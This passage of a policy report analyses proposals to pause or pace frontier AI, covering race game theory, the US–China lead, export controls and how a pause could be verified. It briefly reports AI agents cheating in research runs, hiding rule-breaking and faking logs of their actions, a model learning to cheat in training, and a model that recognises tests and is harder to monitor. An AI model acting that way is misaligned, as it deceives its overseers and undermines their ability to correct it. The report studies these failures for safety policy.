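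In another trial in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model can help to align a stronger one, at least on these ten faults.

This is good evidence that safety research can be fast, but it doesn't clearly favour a long delay. If agents can greatly reduce a known fault in two days, a company doesn't need an extra year for faults of that kind. Amodei's case for more time therefore depends on faults that nobody can yet measure. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public tests for them already existed. They contrast these with harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people can't judge, or finding out what information a model has but leaves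 out of its answers. On those, an automated researcher could make mistakes that nobody noticed. Someone has to work out how to measure success before agents can pursue it, and that could take far longer than two days. This is one reason to take seriously Lifland's doubt that a year or two would be enough.

The repairs also may not last. Anthropic did not check whether they survive extensive further training by trial and error on other tasks, which is the kind of training during which OpenAI's model learned to cheat more. And nobody can tell from the results how much the repairs reduce the danger. The rare failures that matter most might not appear in a deception test at all, so closing 85 per cent of the gap on one does not make a catastrophe 85 per cent less likely.

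### Reading a model's reasoning

Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers tried to cheat in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. In some of these runs, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in others it hid that it had broken a rule. Anthropic thinks it caught most of these attempts because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

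The investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on the same habit. The agents tried hard to fake the records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that they wanted to disguise their reasoning. We know why the agents joined only because the investigators could read that reasoning. OpenAI also searched the reasoning from earlier training runs to find out when the cheating had begun to increase.

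OpenAI has since reported that Astra is harder to monitor, which is a problem for Amodei's argument. Researchers may find more of the faults they need to study in stronger models but learn less about the causes. Safety research could then become less productive over time. That would be a reason to slow down now, while people can still follow much of models' reasoning, and a reason to doubt Bostrom's advice to hurry towards a very capable system and do most of the safety work afterwards.

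A decline in monitorability may not be permanent. OpenAI is using significantly more compute for monitoring, and developers might find ways to train models whose reasoning stays readable. Researchers could test whether the decline continues by training faults into each new model and recording how often people who weren't told about the faults find them. If they found the faults less often with each new model, extra time would be less useful the longer companies waited to take it.

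### No agreed measure of "safe enough"

Some safety engineers think the whole debate lacks a foundation. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, specializes in the safety of systems such as power grids and nuclear plants. The notes to Computer Says Kill's *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf* call the industry's safety benchmarks meaningless statistics at best. Her colleague Boyan Milanov says that alignment will "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. An engineer in HeadTopics' *AI開発一時停止への懐疑論* argues that a safety assessment must address how many people might die, and that the people debating a pause have no data on this. The article also calls it inconsistent to compare AI to nuclear weapons while rejecting the risk assessment methods that nuclear engineers developed.

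Aviation regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate the rate from long records of how parts fail. AI has no such target or records, and testing alone could not easily make up for this. If a model behaves perfectly in 3,000 independent tests, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 uses. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million perfect tests. Even that would not be enough if the model could recognise a test, as Astra often can.

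Khlaaf's criticism is a serious objection to any pause that would end when AI is "safe enough", because nobody could say when that was. It is an equally serious objection to releasing a stronger model on the ground that it is safe. In the nuclear industry, the operator has to make the case that a plant is safe before running it, and by that standard a lack of data is a reason to wait.

Companies could at least measure whether a delay reduces the failures people can already count. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic could use tests its staff had not seen to record how often its agents take forbidden actions before and after the delay to its next model. They could then publish both figures and a list of the safety work done in between. A lower rate might still mean that the agents had become better at hiding these actions, so the evaluators would also need to check how many planted faults they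 could find.

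## Whether a country or company can slow down without losing to rivals

A delay could make Anthropic's next model safer and still leave the world no better off, if Google or a Chinese company used the time to overtake it while taking less care. Whether slowing down means losing depends on what each side expects the other to do, how far ahead the leader is, and how much the follower learns by copying, though opponents of pacing often treat the risk of being overtaken as decisive.

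### When racing is the best choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A pause makes development fully safe and is only temporary, so one country still eventually reaches superintelligence. Racing is faster but carries a 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control, which harms both countries equally.

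Suppose the two are equally capable and the winner takes everything. A safe win is worth 100 points and a safe loss nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent under one of the paper's settings. When losing control costs 100 points, a country that races against a pausing rival can expect

0.82 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100) ≈ 57 points

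If it also paused, it could expect only 50 points. The table shows a country's expected points for every combination, with three different penalties for losing control.

| The country | Its rival | Losing control costs 100 | Costs 400 | Costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Pauses | 57 | 20 | −53 |
| Pauses | Races | 6 | −31 | −104 |
| Races | Races | 28 | −18 | −108 |

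When losing control subtracts 100 points, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 28 points each, although they would get 50 each if both paused.

If the harm from losing control of AI is set at 400 points, a country does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so the outcome depends on trust. At 1,000 points, pausing is better whatever the rival does. By the paper's formulas, mutual restraint can last once the harm exceeds about 159 points, or about 1.6 times the benefit of winning. Above about 886 points, or about nine times the benefit, it requires no trust.

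These thresholds depend on how much speed a country gains by racing. If a country that raced alone had a 68 per cent chance of winning instead of 82, they would fall to 76 and 216 points. A clear lead changes them too. If one country had an 80 per cent chance of winning when both made the same choice, it would readily pause as long as its rival did, but the rival would keep racing unless losing control meant a loss of more than 314 points. Above that level, both would pause without needing to trust each other. A lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to pause, but the country behind will pause only if it fears losing control enough.

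Jones's second example suggests a value for that loss. In it, unlimited wealth raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, while extinction would lose all 6. If losing the race left people as well off as they are now, extinction would mean a loss of 600 points. In that range, what equal rivals do depends on whether they trust each other.

The outcome depends on how leaders see the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of that evidence is two or three years old. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests he is playing the first version of the game. The Roussel paper has seven authors, two of whom also work at the Future of Life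 Institute, which campaigns for a ban, though anyone can check the paper's formulas.

### More competitors, and knowing where they stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an older model in which each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. If every team knows the others' capabilities and regards losing as no better than a disaster, the most capable team will choose only as much safety as its capability lead over the second. If it chose any more, the second team could overtake it.

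If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). If the leader's safety level equals that gap, and a level of 1 means no risk, the average risk of disaster is n/(n + 1). That is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five, because adding teams shrinks the leader's average lead and leaves it less room for caution.

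If no team knew anybody's capability, including its own, the risk would be 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. These are extreme cases rather than forecasts. But American developers are close together and can compare their models on public benchmarks, which puts them in the more dangerous version of the game. Publishing exact capability scores may therefore intensify a race, although evidence that a rival is keeping its promise to slow down may calm one.

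Both models assume each side decides only once. Real rivals could slow down for a month, watch what the others did and speed up again if nobody followed. The models also treat a government as a single person, although Trump, Congress and the companies plainly disagree. They assume the race ends when the first superintelligence arrives. Perhaps most importantly, they leave out copying, since rivals learn from the leader's AI models and a leader that stops would no longer produce new ones for them to learn from.

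### How long the lead is

Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, as reported in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. In October 2025, Epoch put the lag for open models from any country at about three months.

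The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven. Amodei can see at least his own company's unreleased models, which may explain his higher upper figure, though he also has an interest in how the public sees the race. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra nearly tie on one index, but both are already on the market, so the result is weak evidence about the models the companies hold back.

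The US lead also varies by task. China seems to have copied the most in coding, where it is also closest to the United States. Hacking uses many of the same skills, so a seven-month lead in general ability could mean a shorter one in cyberattacks. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks should not rely on the average lead.

The next table assumes that American developers stop completely and their rivals carry on at the same speed.

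| If the lead is | Six weeks would use up | After a year America would be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 per cent of it | 9 months behind |
| 4 months | 34 per cent | 8 months behind |
| 7 months | 20 per cent | 5 months behind |
| 9 months | 15 per cent | 3 months behind |
| 12 months | 11 per cent | Level |

Anthropic's own six-week delay affects only one training run, so it is a smaller sacrifice than this. Amodei still called it "very substantial", as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, because the American companies are so closely matched. His immediate problem is therefore Google rather than China. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI likewise said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out, Business Standard reports. Both have shown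 that a company can accept a delay of some weeks, but it would struggle to keep doing so while its competitors did not. Congress could solve that problem among American companies by binding all of them at once, but it could not bind the Chinese ones.

### A follower that learns from the leader

The second table probably overstates the risk from China, because it assumes that Chinese companies would lose nothing if American companies stopped. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They train on the answers of American models, reuse efficiency tricks that American companies have proved, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price.

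IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, but IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about six and a half of those months. In Gan's model of the same race, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader, so if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up rather than six.

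American companies are trying to stop others from copying their models through distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Middlemen in China already resell access to Claude. Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, distillers can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes.

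America cannot both lengthen its lead by ending the copying and expect a pause to slow China, because Chinese companies that no longer learned from American models would not slow down when the Americans did. A year's halt would then use up 12 months of IFP's 13-month lead without copying. If the copying continued, Gan's follower would also catch up after about 12 months. Either way, America could stop for about a year before China caught up, although Gan's figures are illustrative and IFP had little evidence to work with.

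Milder measures would reduce the American lead by less. On IFP's figures, each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, since a factor of sixteen is four doublings. If American companies gave up half the compute they use to improve models, they would lose about three months of their lead once and then keep pace. Holding finished models back from the public for longer would not slow work inside American companies, and it might not shrink their lead over China at all, because Chinese companies would also have to wait for those models.

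Keeping the lead does not guarantee that the world is safer. In Gan's scenario, the follower keeps racing and learns half as much from its safety research as the leader does. A waiting period like Amodei's then lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. It slows the leader mostly towards the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets the less careful follower catch up. This is a serious objection to a purely American waiting period, but it depends on Chinese developers being less careful, which nobody has established. Reserving minimum shares of compute for safety and customers would also spread the delay more evenly.

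### What export controls add

Anthropic wants to make pacing possible by keeping China further behind. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security for the company, told a Senate committee in written testimony that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap (Chhabra, 2025). *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company asked for tighter controls in July 2026 because of distillation. In November, Amodei backed three bills that lawmakers were trying to add to the annual defence legislation. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad.

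The estimates above support him on the importance of chips. If Chinese companies had half as much compute as American ones instead of a sixteenth, the lead IFP would expect from compute alone would shrink from 13 months to about three. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. So the controls may already account for a good part of the lead. It is less clear how much the lead would grow under stricter controls. Halving China's compute again would add about three months to the lead, and only after its companies had worked with fewer chips for some time.

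Amodei wrote in September that his measures would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes this passage to attack it. But even Anthropic accepted, in a May paper on what the contest might look like in 2028, that Chinese models were "not far behind" despite the American advantage in compute. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven assumptions in that paper, beginning with the idea that everything will be decided within about two years. If the contest lasts much longer, a delay or lead of a few months now matters less.

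### Whether China would slow down too

China's first public responses to the September proposals were hostile. China Daily, a state newspaper, said the American companies wanted to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It likened their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation and for restrictions on China in the same essay.

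Xiang has a point. Amodei's plan relies on the controls to make it safe for America to slow down first, but to the Chinese government they make a slowdown look like a way to keep China behind. If that government expects to be held back whatever it does, it has little reason to slow down voluntarily.

The same answers left room for an agreement. China Daily said the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and pointed to their planned talks on AI safety. China's standards authority and its internet regulator have warned that humans may lose control of AI. China also signed the 2023 declaration on catastrophic risks. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement was narrow and neither country gave up anything it wanted to do.

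Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to obey controls on content, and many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules can delay the release of a chatbot, but they exempt research that does not reach the public. They would not stop a company from training a much stronger model or using it internally, which Amodei's law would restrict.

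Some Chinese developers describe the race much as Americans do. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, expects AI to match his skill at writing low-level chip software within a year. He wrote in September that if he slacked off, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated by Zhang in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). He also doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone. He doesn't speak for his government, but his post suggests that some people in China are also waiting for somebody else to stop.

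After Trump met Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange that it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Amodei applauded the incident channel in a footnote to his November essay. The channel would let one country warn the other about escaped agents before the other country mistook their hacking for an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

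### What a compact could offer

The MIRI treaty and Plan A would both set such limits. Speaking in Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It would coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI, so it would not be a way to slow development unless its members gave it that role.

One expert thinks a slowdown could be harder to agree on than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Gan is more hopeful, because rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. If both countries stop improving their models and continue their safety research, both face less danger and neither gives up its position. But he finds that racing is also stable, so two governments could each prefer a joint pause and never start one. As in the 400-point game, each must believe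 that the other will act, which would depend on some way to check compliance.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who is now at Meta, rely on threats rather than trust to restrain rivals. They expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance, which would lower the reward for racing and could deter such bids. But a state might also attack a project it had misunderstood.

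A less ambitious first agreement could copy Amodei's waiting period. Each country would impose a 60-day wait on its own developers as long as the other did the same. If both complied, neither would lose much ground, and Gan's objection to a one-sided wait would mostly no longer apply. If one government refused, the other would learn something about it that press statements can't reveal, while giving up little.

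### A real constraint or an excuse

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins. On this view, a Chinese government with the strongest AI could dominate everyone else, and a slowdown that helped it get there would be a historic mistake. Bauschard (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees in *The Race to What?* that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model does not obviously lead to military domination, since factories, energy and allies matter too. He also asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

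Other critics think politicians use China as an excuse to avoid rules they would dislike anyway. *Regulate or Compete?* reports that opponents of privacy laws and of breaking up large technology companies made the same argument about China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it had to be. Nobody had a clear answer.

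Qian also examines the advantages that people say will soon put China ahead. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful compute. Some well-known researchers have gone home, yet of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She concludes that the fear of China pulling ahead persists even though China is consistently months behind, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against any limit.

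The fear of losing to rivals is better founded when someone proposes a long halt. No estimate cited here puts America's lead over China at much more than a year, which supports Lifland's conclusion that many years of slowdown would need China's agreement. The same estimates are weak grounds for opposing a delay of a few weeks or a moderate cap on compute. Someone who opposes even those measures could reasonably want to keep a margin for error, but should be willing to say how many months they need. Amodei should give a number too, because he says the lead limits how far democracies can slow down and also wants it to be as large as possible.

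## Whether a pause could be checked, enforced and ended

Neither America nor China would join a long halt unless it could tell whether the other had stopped. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. For AI, that could mean checking how large a training run was, which safety tests a company applied, or how it uses a finished model.

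Most proposals start with compute because data centres are harder to hide than ideas or models, which can be carried out of a building on a hard drive. A 2024 paper summarised in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* calls compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find and count chips, and the few companies that make them can refuse to supply a buyer. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

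During training, all the chips also have to share their results with one another after each step, before the next can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Developers therefore put tens of thousands of chips at one site with very fast connections. Including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes.

Compute is becoming a less complete measure of what a developer is doing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that companies are turning from ever larger pretraining runs to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A rule that counts only pretraining compute would miss the gains from these methods.

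### Registers, inspectors and informers

A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. It would cover nearly everyone who buys chips openly. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who helped write the ten-year pause proposal, told Nautilus that chips leave "massive paper trails", partly because a business that hid $10 million of computers from the tax authorities would lose large tax savings.

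A register would miss smuggled chips and any group of chips too small to declare. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines the second gap in MIRI's own draft treaty, which exempts groups of up to 16 H100s. Somebody could link many such groups over the internet. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, so 20 sites with about $10 million of chips in total could complete a run ten times the treaty's limit in that time. A run as large as Astra's would take some 2,000 sites and $1 billion of chips, even if slow connections did not reduce efficiency. A government could afford that, but it would struggle to keep 2,000 sites secret.

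No international register of AI chips exists yet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that America could introduce in about a year to verify where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Those checks would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips and read the electricity meter, but they can't tell from this whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes to make training impractical by slowing the connections between server racks, which now carry about 400 gigabytes a second. Inspectors could fit devices to the cables to check that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second, about one four-millionth of the current rate.

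Text needs very little capacity. By the post's figures, Google had the equivalent of about 3 million H100s in late 2025, or 30,000 racks of 100, and processed 480 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a month. That is about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 25 kilobytes, a second per rack. But the limit would interfere with video, and it would not stop training inside a single rack, which could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about four months.

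AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a much more intrusive check. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the companies, with read-only access to their messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could notice, for example, that a company had let AI do research on its own, which counting chips would not reveal. Companies already run the monitoring systems, so this could start fairly soon. But it would show Anthropic's trade secrets to Chinese inspectors, and Anthropic has redacted evidence even from the METR evaluators it invited in. Inspectors would also see nothing at undeclared laboratories.

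Features built into chips could do some of this work with fewer people. A chip can prove roughly where it is by replying to a signal from a known server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The 2024 paper suggests a second processor that holds a licence and stops the chip if a regulator doesn't renew it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) concerns chips that could slow down AI work on command. These chip features are the least ready of the methods. Millions of chips in use lack them, hackers might learn to trigger an off-switch, and a government that holds a chip for years has plenty of time to defeat its protections. The MIRI draft therefore relies on inspectors with continuous physical access until the technology is good enough.

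Intelligence agencies can already look for undeclared sites. Satellites would show a large new building with its own power supply, and intercepted messages might reveal an unusual order for cooling equipment. The agencies are less useful against a secret training run inside an ordinary commercial data centre. They can also be slow. Iran had been working for some years on a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom before America, Britain and France revealed it in 2009.

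A whistleblower can report what satellites can't detect, such as an order to disguise a training run as customer service. Frontier training takes many skilled people, and more than a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed a letter about slowing down. Democracies can introduce protections for whistleblowers fairly easily. In an authoritarian state, a whistleblower might go to prison, so whistleblowing would work less well where outsiders most needed it. Whistleblowing may also become less useful everywhere, because a project that gives most of its research to AI has fewer employees who could report it.

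Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) suggests that every pause may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. Governments using registers, inspectors and satellites together would probably detect a run that used 100,000 chips, but they can't be expected to detect one that used 100. Whether a pause can be enforced therefore depends on how large a dangerous run has to be, and that size falls as training methods improve.

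Detecting violations also achieves nothing without consequences for the violator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes denying advanced chips to any state that an international agency has not certified as regulating frontier AI properly. This would be a strong threat to a country that imports its chips, but a weaker one to a country with a large stockpile or its own chip factories. If America or China cheated, the most likely penalty would be that the other resumed frontier AI development.

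### A pause built into the chips

The ten-year proposal is for a *hardwired pause*, intended to make cheating physically harder. It relies on the difference between training a model, which changes its weights, and running it, called inference, which does not. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who worked on the proposal, told Nautilus that a chip could restrict the operations that training needs and still run existing models very efficiently.

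One way to make an inference-only chip is to build an approved model's weights into its circuits. Taalas, a start-up, already makes such chips. It says it changes only two of about 100 metal layers for each new model and can ship the chips two months after it receives the weights. Few customers want hardware that can run only one model when a better one will appear within months. If frontier training stopped, the model would stay current and the chip would be a better investment.

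Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Governments would find and register the existing training-capable chips, and check that they were used only to run models, not to train them. As factories produced more inference-only chips, owners would retire the old ones. Scientists could keep some training-capable chips at internationally governed sites for research that they declared in advance. Governments could start restricting training before the new chips were available. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring American companies to use all their compute for inference as a stopgap.

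The people who wrote the proposal think the scale of frontier training makes cheating easier to detect. In Mint, three of them say that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond Astra, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were doing something else. Fithian says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. They admit that the plan needs a thorough count of existing chips, strict monitoring of factories and patience from both governments. Companies that own an approved model might also become protected monopolies unless regulators limited their prices.

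A decade seems optimistic for a pause that limits the scale of training but not research, because research reduces the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute fell by two-thirds each year, the estimate the MIRI draft uses, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take only two after ten years. Progress would slow during a pause, since researchers could no longer test their ideas on the largest runs. But even if the compute needed fell by only one-third each year, fewer than 2,000 chips would be enough. The MIRI draft says that the length of the pause depends on this rate.

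Phone chips differ enough from AI chips that monitors could tell which a factory was making, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chips that can train AI models may look much more like chips that can only run them, so inspectors would have to study each design.

The plan would also do nothing about dangerous models that already exist. An agent that can hack into companies can do so from an inference-only chip, so rules would have to cover how people run such models, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out. A model built into a circuit might be harder to make safe, because its owner could not simply update the weights after someone found a way around its safeguards.

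Inference can also contribute to AI progress. Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between companies that use inference to give customers better answers and those that use it to train new models. In training, a model produces millions of attempts at a problem, and a smaller amount of training on the best ones produces its successor. A developer evading a pause could generate the attempts on legal inference-only chips and do the training on a modest number of hidden older chips. The inference-only chips would partly prevent this only if their weights were fixed, so that they could not run the improved model.

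### What happens while everyone waits

*Compute overhang* is the extra capacity that builds up when chips and methods improve but nobody is allowed to use them to train stronger models. A reader of AI Impacts explains why AI may be unusual in building up an overhang. Most technologies are held back mainly by research on the technology itself, so nothing builds up when that research stops. AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

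Better methods would multiply the effect of the extra chips. At the rate Gan assumes, computing capacity would grow 16-fold during a two-year pause. If the compute needed for a given ability also fell to a ninth, a developer's next training run could have as much effect as one using 144 times the compute of its last.

In Gan's model of a single company, a jump of this kind can be less dangerous than a gradual climb. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the total hazard even if nobody learns anything about safety from it. Waiting adds about 0.03 to the total hazard, but the company then catches up quickly and spends less time at dangerous levels, which subtracts about 0.20. The benefit disappears if the pause begins after month 12.8 of the 18-month scenario. The result assumes that danger rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster, as Amodei's case for pacing implies, the jump could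 cancel the benefit.

Growing compute also makes cheating quicker. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. According to the post, existing models help to build new ones, so the last steps toward a dangerous model take less time than the earlier ones. The more advanced AI is when governments freeze it, the less warning they would have before a country that broke the freeze built a dangerous model.

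### An agreement with a clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) calculates how this warning time shrinks. In its example, two countries pause when one is six months ahead, and both continue their safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, but compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen model. After a year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would catch one started in the first month before it reached the leader's model, but not one started a year later.

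Gan then asks whether each country would keep its word. He assumes that cooperation is worth 2.5 points to each, an open race 1 point, and a successful secret advance 3.2 points. If the other side catches the cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. A cheat that faces a probability p of being caught can therefore expect

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

This is no better than honest cooperation once p reaches 32 per cent. Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and that the follower needs w months to catch up. The chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

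m ≥ 0.383 / w

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 points that country gains by avoiding a race. With the costs Gan assumes, they would pay for a monitoring rate of up to 0.056 a month.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate that deters it | Highest rate the countries would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
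| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, even though neither country has cheated and the gap between them has not changed. If both countries also prove they are doing the same safety research, it can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the first day.

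The dates are illustrative, since Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and different values would move every date. He counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets it would reveal, and counting those would shorten the agreement. He also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In his scenario, a follower that cheated from the beginning would overtake the leader's frozen model, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule. The follower would therefore gain little by cheating if only finishing first mattered.

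Deterrence is also a low standard, because a country that cheats despite a 32 per cent chance of being caught still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Keeping its chance of success below 10 per cent would require an initial monitoring rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times the rate the countries would pay for.

The basic argument is sound even if the dates are not. It favours plans that control the supply of chips over plans that only limit their use. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years and the hardwired pause ten, which would take both far past any of Gan's dates. But both would stop training compute from growing freely. Better methods would still shorten the warning time, though more slowly. Cheaper monitoring would help too. IFP recommended in its August report that countries with national AI institutes work together on technology for checking agreements.

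### Deciding when to start again

Finke looked for guidance in earlier treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, and the environment. He found none that said what success would look like. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. An AI agreement that is supposed to end when AI becomes safe also needs to describe what success would look like.

He grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training by four criteria. *Accuracy* means the condition shows whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it. *Verifiability* means everyone can tell when the condition has been met. *Sovereignty* means a country keeps enough control over its own affairs, including a way out. *Precedent* means something similar has worked before. He gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least.

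| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit has no stated end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
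| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Only progress in safety and preparation gets a high grade for accuracy, and its medium grade for verifiability looks too high. Finke himself gives an example of a misleading test. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A treaty based on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

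The absence of incidents is easier to observe, but it mostly shows that the permitted models are safe, not that stronger ones would be. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could also cause an incident deliberately. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme for companies, uses a narrower condition. When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, its developer and other developers stop related work until they have analysed the problem and put safeguards in place. That gives researchers something specific to fix, though it assumes the test detects the danger.

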